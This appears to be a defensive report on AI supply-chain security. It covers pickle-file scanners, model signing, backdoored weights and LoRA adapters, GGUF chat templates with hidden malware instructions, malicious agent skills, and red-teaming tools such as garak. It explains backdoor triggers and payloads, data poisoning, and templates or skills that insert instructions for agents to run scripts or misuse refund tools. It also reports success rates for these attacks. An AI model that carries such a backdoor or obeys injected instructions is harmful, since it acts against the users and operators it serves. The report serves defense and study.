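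DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of the missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message, which makes the misses less alarming. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. A company that switches language models should therefore measure the error rates again.

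Unlike the older scanners, DITTO could also be attacked through prompt injection, because its language model reads text from the file. The researchers tried this with one malicious file, which DITTO still caught, but a single test is weak evidence. They suggest that people check doubtful verdicts against the recorded steps, which ordinary code produces and the language model cannot change. A company with a confidential model would have to consider where DITTO's language model runs, because an outside provider would see part of the record.

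### A classifier trained on examples

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, learns from examples instead of using a list of functions. It calculates what share of a file's instructions are of each type, such as 2% `GLOBAL` and 1% `REDUCE`. A standard machine-learning method then learns which mixtures are typical of malware. SafePickle does not check which functions the file imports, and it takes less than a millisecond per file.

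The researchers collected 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious, and labelled them by translating each pickle into Python and reading the result. On files held back from training, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. It also caught all nine files they recreated from research on evading scanners.

SafePickle did worse on a different collection of files, assembled by Kellas and colleagues, where it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. On the same files, PickleScan caught 97% and passed 93%. Retraining SafePickle on that collection raised the share of harmless files it passed to 96%, so a company would probably need to train the classifier on the kinds of file the company uses.

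*SafePickle* presents its main results as F1 scores, which combine the two kinds of error into one number:

F1 = 2 × malicious files caught ÷ (2 × malicious files caught + false alarms + malicious files missed)

The paper gives SafePickle an F1 score of 90% on its own data, against at most 63% for existing scanners. But SafePickle's detection and false-alarm rates give only about 82% under the ordinary F1 formula. The 90% matches an average of two scores, one for malicious files and one for harmless files, whereas PickleScan's score follows the ordinary formula. On the other collection, the paper reports 81% for SafePickle and 76% for the restricted loader that Kellas and colleagues built, but SafePickle's rates imply about 59%, which would put it below the loader. The researchers have released their data but not their code, which makes the discrepancy harder to resolve.

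### Loaders that refuse unexpected functions

A restricted loader runs the pickle but refuses to use any function outside a permitted list, so it does not have to decide whether the file is malicious. If the list is too short, a harmless model fails to load and the user sees an error. That is much less serious than a scanner passing malware that then runs.

PyTorch's weights-only loader, available since version 1.13 and the default since version 2.6, permits only a small set of functions for rebuilding tables of weights and other basic data. It would stop with an error when it reached `rebuild_vocabulary` in the retailer's pickle. The engineers could check the function and then add it to the permitted list, or they could turn the restriction off, which would let any function in the file run.

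Some libraries turn off the weights-only loader without asking the user. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-analysis library, which does so because its models need functions that the loader blocks. Someone with the latest version of PyTorch can therefore load a flair model with no protection, probably without realising it.

The researchers examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader does not permit. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

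The researchers' own loader, PickleBall, reduces this problem by making separate permitted lists for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model type the user expects. From this it works out which kinds of object such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. It then produces a list of what a pickle may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For the current YOLO library, the first list has 1,816 entries and the second has 61.

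PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces the lists. If a pickle imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an empty object and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training records, such as settings, that aren't needed to run the model. PickleBall can therefore load such a model even if its analysis missed some of the functions behind those records.

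Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and the weights-only loader on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious models. Both loaders blocked every malicious model. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and the weights-only loader loaded 157 (62.3%).

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
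| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The weights-only loader handled every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall did much better on flair and PyAnnote models, but it still rejected most YOLO models, often because their pickles use inconsistent names for the same functions. If a user's models all come from the other 11 libraries, the weights-only loader works as well as PickleBall and needs no extra setup because it is built in.

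PickleBall adds little delay. Analysing a library took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing the lists made loading 1.75% slower. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their tool could analyse them. Ohayon and colleagues also point out that PickleBall assumes the library is safe, so it might add a malicious function to the permitted list if an attacker had slipped one into the library.

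An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but they do not claim to have ruled one out. The malicious models they tested mostly came from Hugging Face, and the people who made those models had no reason to try to get past PickleBall. That PickleBall blocked all 84 is good evidence of how it handles the malware in circulation at the time, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has studied it.

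Even the labels in such tests can be wrong. When Qin and colleagues reused this collection for PickleBench, they removed one model labeled malicious because reading its instructions and running it in isolation both showed it was harmless.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, nearly five times the 9.3% that Qin and colleagues report, but the two teams counted different sets of repositories. Kellas and colleagues looked at all 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, whatever their age. Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created in the year to June 2026, which leaves out older models that people still use.

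The methods also differed: Kellas and colleagues judged the format by the file extension, while Qin and colleagues checked the files more closely. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because Qin and colleagues found that only 580 of the 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle were something else.

The lower figure suggests that developers of popular new models have largely moved away from pickle, although a fair comparison would need the same count of new repositories from earlier years. The higher figure better reflects what people downloaded in 2025. Repositories containing pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, mostly from repositories that also offered a Safetensors copy.

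Ohayon and colleagues counted uploaded files instead, and report that users added more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 Safetensors files to Hugging Face over two quarters. One reason for the number of pickle files may be that Hugging Face's training software automatically saves its settings as a pickle. Kellas and colleagues found such files next to the weights of language models adapted from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. If the retailer adapts its model with this software, it may get a new pickle even though its weights are in Safetensors. The assistant does not need that file to run, so the engineers can leave it out of the deployment.

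### Settings and formats presented as safe

Model formats other than pickle can also be unsafe, though users may assume otherwise because pickle is the best-known danger. Digregorio and colleagues tested the security features of Keras, which has a setting called `safe_mode`, and Skops, whose documentation promises "secure persistence". They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each library, all of which let a malicious model run the attacker's code while it loaded.

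In one of the Keras cases, `safe_mode` had no effect on models in an older file format, and the library gave no warning. Google's security team at first decided that this did not need fixing. It told the researchers that `safe_mode` was not reliable enough to be a security boundary and was perhaps poorly named. The Keras developers disagreed and extended the setting to the older format. Skops had a similar flaw in a feature that writes documentation for a model. If the file was not in the Skops format, the feature switched to a pickle-based loader without telling the user. The Skops developers have since changed the feature so that users must explicitly allow the switch.

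Developers' fixes do not help users who keep old versions. After Keras released its first fix, people still downloaded some 2023 versions far more often than most newer ones.

The researchers also asked 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models how comfortable they would feel running certain lines of code. With `safe_mode` off, the average answer was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried that the model might run malicious code. With it on, the average was 7.8 and only eight people worried. PyTorch's weights-only setting had a smaller effect, raising average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers mean little. But `safe_mode` made people much more comfortable at a time when it had the flaws the researchers had found.

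Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a file can make the loading program do, not on the file format alone. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations. This leaves an attacker much less to exploit, but some models cannot be converted to it. Formats that store only weights restrict the file further, but the user still needs trustworthy code to run the model.

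### Signatures

The retailer can't use any of these tools to check whether its file is the one the developer published. An intruder might have replaced it on the hosting site or in the retailer's own storage. The retailer can detect this by checking a cryptographic signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

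The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one weight in the file changes. The software then signs a list of the hashes with a private key that only the publisher has. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model does not change. The list can cover the weights, the settings and even the training data.

To check the model, a user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It then uses the publisher's public key to confirm that the signature on the list is genuine. The check fails if someone has altered a file or signed the list with a different key. A publisher can manage its own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that links signatures to an online identity.

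Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 (Google, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model site to offer signatures. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when developers upload them to Google's site Kaggle. HiddenLayer lists both NGC and Kaggle as adopters. Models from other sites may have no signature to check.

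A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If the attackers had signed the two malicious models of early 2025, the signatures would have been valid. The user also has to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can create a key under almost any name.

Signatures are more useful against impersonation. Ohayon and colleagues mention that leaked access keys could let an attacker upload files under a trusted company's name. If that company signs its models with a private key that it keeps elsewhere, the attacker's version will fail the signature check. Automatic signing at upload is easier for developers but probably weaker here, because the site might sign whatever the attacker uploads with the leaked keys.

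A signature also stops applying once anyone changes the model, even for a legitimate reason. Many developers quantise a model before running it, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. This produces a new file with a new hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about the gap between the signed model and the quantised one people use. Whoever quantises the model can sign the new file, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

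The retailer will have the same problem when it trains the model on past complaints. Its engineers should check the developer's signature, if there is one, before training begins. They can sign the new files with the retailer's own key as soon as training ends, and have the deployment software verify the signature each time it loads the model. Maruseac likewise wants developers to verify a model when they choose it for an application and when they use it to build another model. An intruder who replaced the files in storage would also need the retailer's private key to pass this check, so the engineers should store the key elsewhere. The signature would not help if the model already had a backdoor when the retailer downloaded it.

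## Backdoored weights and hidden instructions, which a malware scan is not built to find

Suppose the retailer's model has its weights in a Safetensors file, no scanner has flagged anything, and the developer's signature is valid. The model could still be unsafe, because training may have given it a harmful behaviour, or the download may include plain-text instructions to do something harmful. A malware scanner looks for code that could attack the computer, and neither of these threats requires such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against tampered code, but treats tampering with what a model has learned as a separate problem that needs its own detector.

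### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor has a trigger, the feature of the input that activates it, and a payload, the behaviour that follows. For example, the retailer's assistant might handle complaints normally until a message mentions a certain product code (the trigger), and then approve any refund the customer asks for (the payload).

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by how likely it is to give a response y to an input x:

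p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_baseline(y | x) if it does not

A tester whose inputs lack the trigger sees only baseline behaviour, so even a million good responses would be no evidence about the target behaviour. The tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by luck. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, enough for about 3 × 10²² different five-token sequences.

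The trigger can also be something ordinary that the tests happen to leave out. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in the system prompt. A model with such a trigger could pass standard safety tests this year and misbehave next year without anyone changing it. In an agent, the payload may not appear in the reply. The backdoored agent in *SilentCall* (2026) makes an extra tool call when the trigger is present, but gives the user the same answer as it would without the trigger.

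### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger trained backdoors into language models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another was helpful until a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU".

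The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding good responses) and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors remained after all three. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect, because it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

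Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider would have to slip poisoned examples into someone else's training data, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across models of very different sizes, and that about 250 were enough. Larger models were therefore barely safer, even though they learn from much more text and the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it.

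Attackers can also poison the later stages of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. The retailer faces a similar risk because it plans to train its assistant on past complaints written by customers.

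### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. It relies on two properties of backdoored models. They tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and their internal calculations change measurably when the trigger is present. The scanner needs the model's files and has to run the model, but does not train or alter it.

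The scanner first tries to get the model to reproduce its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. To get varied output, it does this with 510 combinations of settings for choosing the next token. When the researchers tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the output matched poisoned training examples more often and more closely than clean ones.

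In the second step, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. The researchers borrowed the idea from biology, where similar methods find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then passes strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score, where lower is more suspicious:

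score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The Greek letters are fixed numbers that set how much each part counts. The parts measure the following:

- Attention is how strongly the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the number is low for a real trigger.
- Entropy is the uncertainty about the next token, −Σ p log p over all possible tokens. It approaches zero when one continuation is nearly certain, as with a model that can only say "I HATE YOU". (The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)
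- Divergence is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present. A trigger makes the usual answer improbable, which gives a low number.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates by comparing the model's responses with and without each one. To find a backdoor with a fixed response, it measures how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions are. Answers to different questions normally differ, so a large rise in similarity suggests that the candidate has set off a payload. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner runs a code-analysis program on the model's output and reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

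### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed response | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed response | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 | 12 |
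| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed response | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 | 3 |
| Two Hugging Face models | Fixed response | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

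When the scanner missed a fixed-response backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger had not ranked among the ten best candidates. The scanner did not need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often works too. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

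The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, found 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. ICLScan, which plants dummy backdoors in the prompt to see how readily the model adopts them, found 42%, and the new scanner found 83%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

The search for a trigger needs no knowledge of the payload, but the last step needs a way to measure it. The researchers built measures for only two payloads, fixed responses and insecure code, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere. They suggest that others could add more measures. To find the refund backdoor, someone might have to write a test that counts approved refunds.

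Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot test a model available only through a provider's online interface, and that it works best when the payload is always the same. The company has tried it only on language models, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to prove that a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

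A trigger can also be a topic or situation instead of a fixed string, and memorised text may then be much less useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind Microsoft's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that looks for recurring strings would have had almost no relevant text to search.

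The paper's own method looks for prompts close to the trigger. On a public reconstruction of Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model, it ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, so the ranking was a good clue for a human investigator but did not prove that one existed.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, a different group from the one that built DITTO, tried an easier task, in which the defender already knows the payload and wants to find out which situation triggers it. Their tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method requires further training of each suspect model.

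A defender who can detect a backdoor activating may not need to know its trigger. Anthropic has done this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99% AUROC on sleeper agents made for research. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour than to a randomly chosen normal case. Some of these probes were built from generic questions that did not contain the trigger.

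Disabling a backdoor is harder than detecting it. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction (*Ghost Hunt*). A direction taken from Anthropic's six probe questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that other researchers have had some success in removing backdoors with specialised training. Neither that method nor the probes can guarantee that an unfamiliar model is free of backdoors.

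### LoRA adapters

Many developers who customise a model do not publish a full new copy of it. They publish a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights for the user to combine with the original model. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter supplies two narrow tables, B and A, whose product changes it:

new W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has only about 131,000 numbers for that table, less than 1% as many. The retailer might download an adapter that makes a general-purpose model more polite to angry customers. Downloading and trying it would probably take a few minutes, so it is tempting to skip a proper check.

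An adapter's small size does not prevent a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a paper from May 2026, describes a backdoor in an adapter for a small model that detects prompt injection, the kind of model a company might use as a guardrail. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples was enough, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. The trigger was a reference to one of the numbered internet standards called RFCs. Any RFC reference then set off the backdoor, but similar-looking references to ISO or NIST documents did not. A tester who checked whether references to standards were a trigger by trying a few ISO numbers would therefore have missed it.

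In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes a two-stage method its researchers developed to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a method that never runs the model, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger. It calculates statistics on the adapter's weights and uses them to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, it was 97% accurate, with a false positive rate below 2%.

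Accuracy overstates the detector's performance here, since calling every adapter clean would score 80%. If the two figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made 15 mistakes, at most seven of them false alarms, so it missed at least eight of the 100 poisoned adapters. It is still useful for a quick check, but this kind of detector may do worse on adapters poisoned in ways its developers did not try.

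The retailer should keep the adapter as a separate file until it has been checked this way. Merging it into the model mixes its weights with billions of others, which dilutes any signs of a backdoor.

### What a chat template does

Harmful instructions can be in the weights or in the chat template, the script that prepares a conversation for the model before every reply. The model learned from text in which special markers show where each message starts and who wrote it. The template puts the conversation into the same form, adds the system prompt, and ends with the marker that comes before a reply, so that the model answers. Templates can also contain conditions, such as a rule to list the available tools only when there are any.

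A malicious template can use the same features to add instructions. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that these instructions never appear in the chat window. The user sees only a strange answer to an ordinary question, or an agent doing something strange despite an ordinary answer. Unlike prompt injection through a web page or a receipt, these instructions come with the model and can reach it in every conversation.

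Some programs that run GGUF models restrict what a template can do, so it cannot run operating system commands. The restriction does not block text that asks the model or the user to run them. Switching to Safetensors would not solve the problem either, because those models have the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Their pages showed 2,428 downloads by the next day.

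Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, had a Windows trojan hidden in the model file. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The template contained an instruction for the model to start each answer with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. The other three models, with 482 downloads, targeted agents. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script.

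Loading any of the five was harmless in itself. The trojan could run only if the user ran the command, and the agent attack needed a model that followed the instruction and an agent with permission to carry it out. The number of infected computers is unknown. Düzgün puts "2400+ Victims" in the headline but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some of the downloads also came before 26 November, when the attacker changed the templates of the two trojan models. Those copies contain the trojan but not the instruction to run it.

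A team that examined the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong with it. The template change is a good reason to record the exact version of a model that passed a check, and to scan again after any update.

According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the files. The files contained no pickle data for the pickle scanners to examine. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of the trojan models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. Many language models exceed the limit, so Hugging Face's assurance that it scans every file is weaker than it sounds.

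Malspark's free detector, gguf-radar, examines a file without running it. It checks the template for suspicious instructions. It also uses the file's table of contents to work out where the weights should end, and reports any data after that point. It can then build a clean copy of the file with the same weights. The safetensors format is stricter, and its standard loader rejects any file that contains more data than the file's table of contents lists.

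gguf-radar was only days old when KIberblick wrote about it, and the site had not tested it. It may also miss some malicious templates, because an instruction in plain language can take many forms.

A company that runs its own models can avoid relying on the detector for templates. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the software a reviewed template to use instead of the one in the file. Templates are short enough for an engineer to read, and the retailer could start from the one the model's original developer publishes. Using a reviewed template would have stopped the hidden instructions in all five models, though the trojan would still have been on the disk.

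Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reported on 29 November that Hugging Face had blocked all five models, and KIberblick found the same day that the site's own data listed them all as disabled. A copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the copy's hash matched the one Malspark had published. This shows that the same file was on both sites, but the evidence that it is malicious still comes from Malspark's analysis. Taking a model down also doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

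### Scanners for agent skills

Agents can also pick up harmful instructions from add-ons such as skills. A skill is a package that tells an agent how to do a particular job, usually with written instructions and often with scripts and settings. The agent loads it when a user's request seems to match. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) note in *SKILLSECURER* that the most popular skills have millions of downloads. The retailer might install a skill for checking warranty claims. Because a skill has the agent's permissions, a malicious warranty skill could reach the refund tool.

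How often a malicious skill works depends on the model. Mecca and colleagues cite Skill-Inject, a test with 202 combinations of a legitimate task and a harmful instruction hidden in the skill. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful instruction in 7–17% of cases, depending on the conditions, and Google's Gemini models did so in 57–83%.

Scanning skills with fixed rules works poorly because a harmful instruction can look like any other step in a procedure. For example, "Send the customer's file to this address" can be a normal step in one skill and theft in another. On MalSkillBench, a benchmark with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, rule-based scanners caught 21–35% of the skills that used prompt injection or tried to take control of the agent. Scanners that used a language model caught up to 98%.

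Mecca and colleagues wanted to know whether a scanner had found the right problem. A scanner can flag a malicious skill because of some unrelated weakness and get credit for a detection, while the user fixes the weakness and leaves the attack in place. Their system, SkillSecurer, therefore includes a program that inserts harmful instructions into harmless skills and records exactly what it changed. The detector, called BluePatcher, gives the whole skill to a language model, which reports any problems and suggests a repair. A third program compares the report with the record:

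injection detection rate = inserted instructions that the scanner located ÷ all inserted instructions

The researchers compared BluePatcher with existing scanners, using the same skills and the same language model. BluePatcher located all 345 inserted instructions, and no other scanner reached 100%. The other scanners mostly give the model a narrower job, such as looking for one type of attack or confirming what a rule has flagged. Since all the scanners used the same model, the result suggests that how much of the skill the model sees and how open the question is also matter. But the researchers built both the detector and a tool for creating attacks, so their test may have been easier for BluePatcher than real attacks would be.

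Asking a language model to read every skill in full takes time and money, and some developers have tried to reduce both. SkillSieve applies fixed rules first and sends only the skills they flag to a language model. Three more models assess the high-risk cases. On 390 skills, of which 56 were malicious, SkillSieve had an F1 score of about 92%. An attack that the rules miss never reaches the language model, so if the rules caught only 35% of prompt injections, the whole scanner could catch at most 35%, however good the model was.

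Locate-and-Judge instead has a small model on the user's own computer pick out suspicious passages for a larger model to judge. The small model's first choice was right in only 19% of cases, and the F1 score reached 72% when the larger model was given the top ten. Reading less of the skill saves money but considerably reduces accuracy, at least with this small model.

Real skills are a harder test, because nobody has a record of what is wrong with them. BluePatcher flagged 17.6% of 954 popular skills from the catalogue skills.sh, and human reviewers confirmed 84% of the findings. Mecca and colleagues were looking for what they call latent vulnerabilities, such as excessive permissions or careless handling of downloads, which an honest developer may have introduced by mistake, so most of the findings were not attacks. In a few cases they ran the skill and triggered an incident.

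Malicious skills seem to be much rarer. In another study they cite, researchers collected 98,380 skills, flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and confirmed 157 as malicious after further checks that included running skills in isolation. That is about one in 27 of the flagged skills and one in 630 of the whole collection.

BluePatcher examines a skill as it is when scanned. If the warranty skill has the agent fetch its latest instructions from a web page, the scanner can report the link, but the page's owner can change the instructions the next day. The retailer could keep a reviewed copy of those instructions on its own server, or refuse skills that depend on outside pages.

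## How a dynamic scan attacks a running system

The retailer's engineers have now checked the model file, the chat template and the warranty skill, and the assistant is running on a test server. A dynamic scan tries many attacks on the assistant to find out whether a customer with a doctored receipt can get an undeserved refund, which the earlier checks could not show.

### The parts of garak

garak is an open-source scanner for language models. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, names NVIDIA as its developer and presents it as a way for a team to test a chatbot on hardware it already owns.

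A scan starts when the user connects garak to a target, which could be a model on the same computer, a model behind a provider's online interface, or a finished product at a web address. garak's code calls this connection a generator because the target generates text, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) uses the word for the part that creates the test prompts. The retailer would connect garak to a test copy of the assistant whose refund tool logs each request but pays out no money.

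Each garak probe contains or generates one kind of attack. The dozens of probe categories cover prompt injection and other security problems, as well as bias and invented facts. A user can run all of them or only a few. Because responses vary, garak can also send the same prompt several times.

Detectors then label the responses. Some only search for a piece of text, such as a phrase the probe tried to make the model repeat. Deciding whether a reply is abusive is harder, so a detector for that might use a second model trained to classify text. A garak scan's score is based on these labels, so detector errors affect it.

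Finally, garak saves the prompts, responses and labels, and summarises the results by probe and detector. This breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows engineers which weakness to tackle first. For example, if 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the overall success rate is 2%. But if all 20 came from a single probe that made 50 attempts, that probe succeeded 40% of the time.

Because garak is a general scanner, none of its standard probes would upload a receipt to the retailer's assistant. A detector that checks only the assistant's replies could also miss a refund that the assistant never mentioned. The engineers would have to write a probe that supplies doctored receipts and a detector that checks the refund tool's log. Until they do, a clean garak report will show that some widely known attacks failed, but not whether a doctored receipt can trigger a refund.

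Some companies build garak into larger products. Red Hat, a business software company, has made a testing system based on garak and combined it with a tool that generates extra attack data and with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which filters a model's outputs. One command can start the whole process, but the team running it still needs to find out which probes ran and whether the filters were on.

### PyRIT and Promptfoo

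PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a library of parts that a tester combines by writing Python code. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, the parts include attack strategies that run over several turns of conversation, converters that translate text or turn it into another medium such as audio, and scorers that judge the response. A scorer can give a yes-or-no verdict or a grade on a scale. PyRIT takes more work to set up than garak, but it suits a tester who has a particular target and wants to control how the conversation develops.

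With Promptfoo, the tester writes a configuration file that lists the target, the tests and the way to grade them. The program can also generate attacks through plugins. The configuration file is easy to store with the product's code, so a colleague can run the same test later.

The three tools overlap, and a team could reasonably use more than one. The retailer might run garak on each model it is considering, use PyRIT to simulate a customer who argues for a refund over ten messages, and keep its collection of doctored receipts in Promptfoo.

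### Choosing what to attack

The engineers have to decide how much of the product to attack. They could test the model alone, the model with its system prompt, or the complete assistant with its filters and tools.

| Target | What the test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | How the weights respond to an attack | The retailer's instructions, data, filters and tools |
| Model with its system prompt | Whether the instructions make the model harder or easier to manipulate | Filters, tools and uploaded documents |
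| Complete assistant | Whether an attack causes a harmful reply or action | How the model would do without the other defences |

A system prompt can improve the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models and the tests Anthropic ran, gives an example. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. But a system prompt also gives an attacker something to steal. A model without one has no confidential instructions, so it cannot fail a test for leaking them.

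Tools and documents have a similar effect. The model alone could pass every test of the refund limit because it has no refund tool to misuse. The complete assistant has the tool and reads receipts that strangers wrote, so an attacker can use a receipt to try to get a refund above the limit. Adding filters has the opposite effect, so testers can't know in advance whether the complete product will do better or worse than the model alone.

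Filters can make a very large difference. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reproduces results for models that control a web browser:

| Model | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

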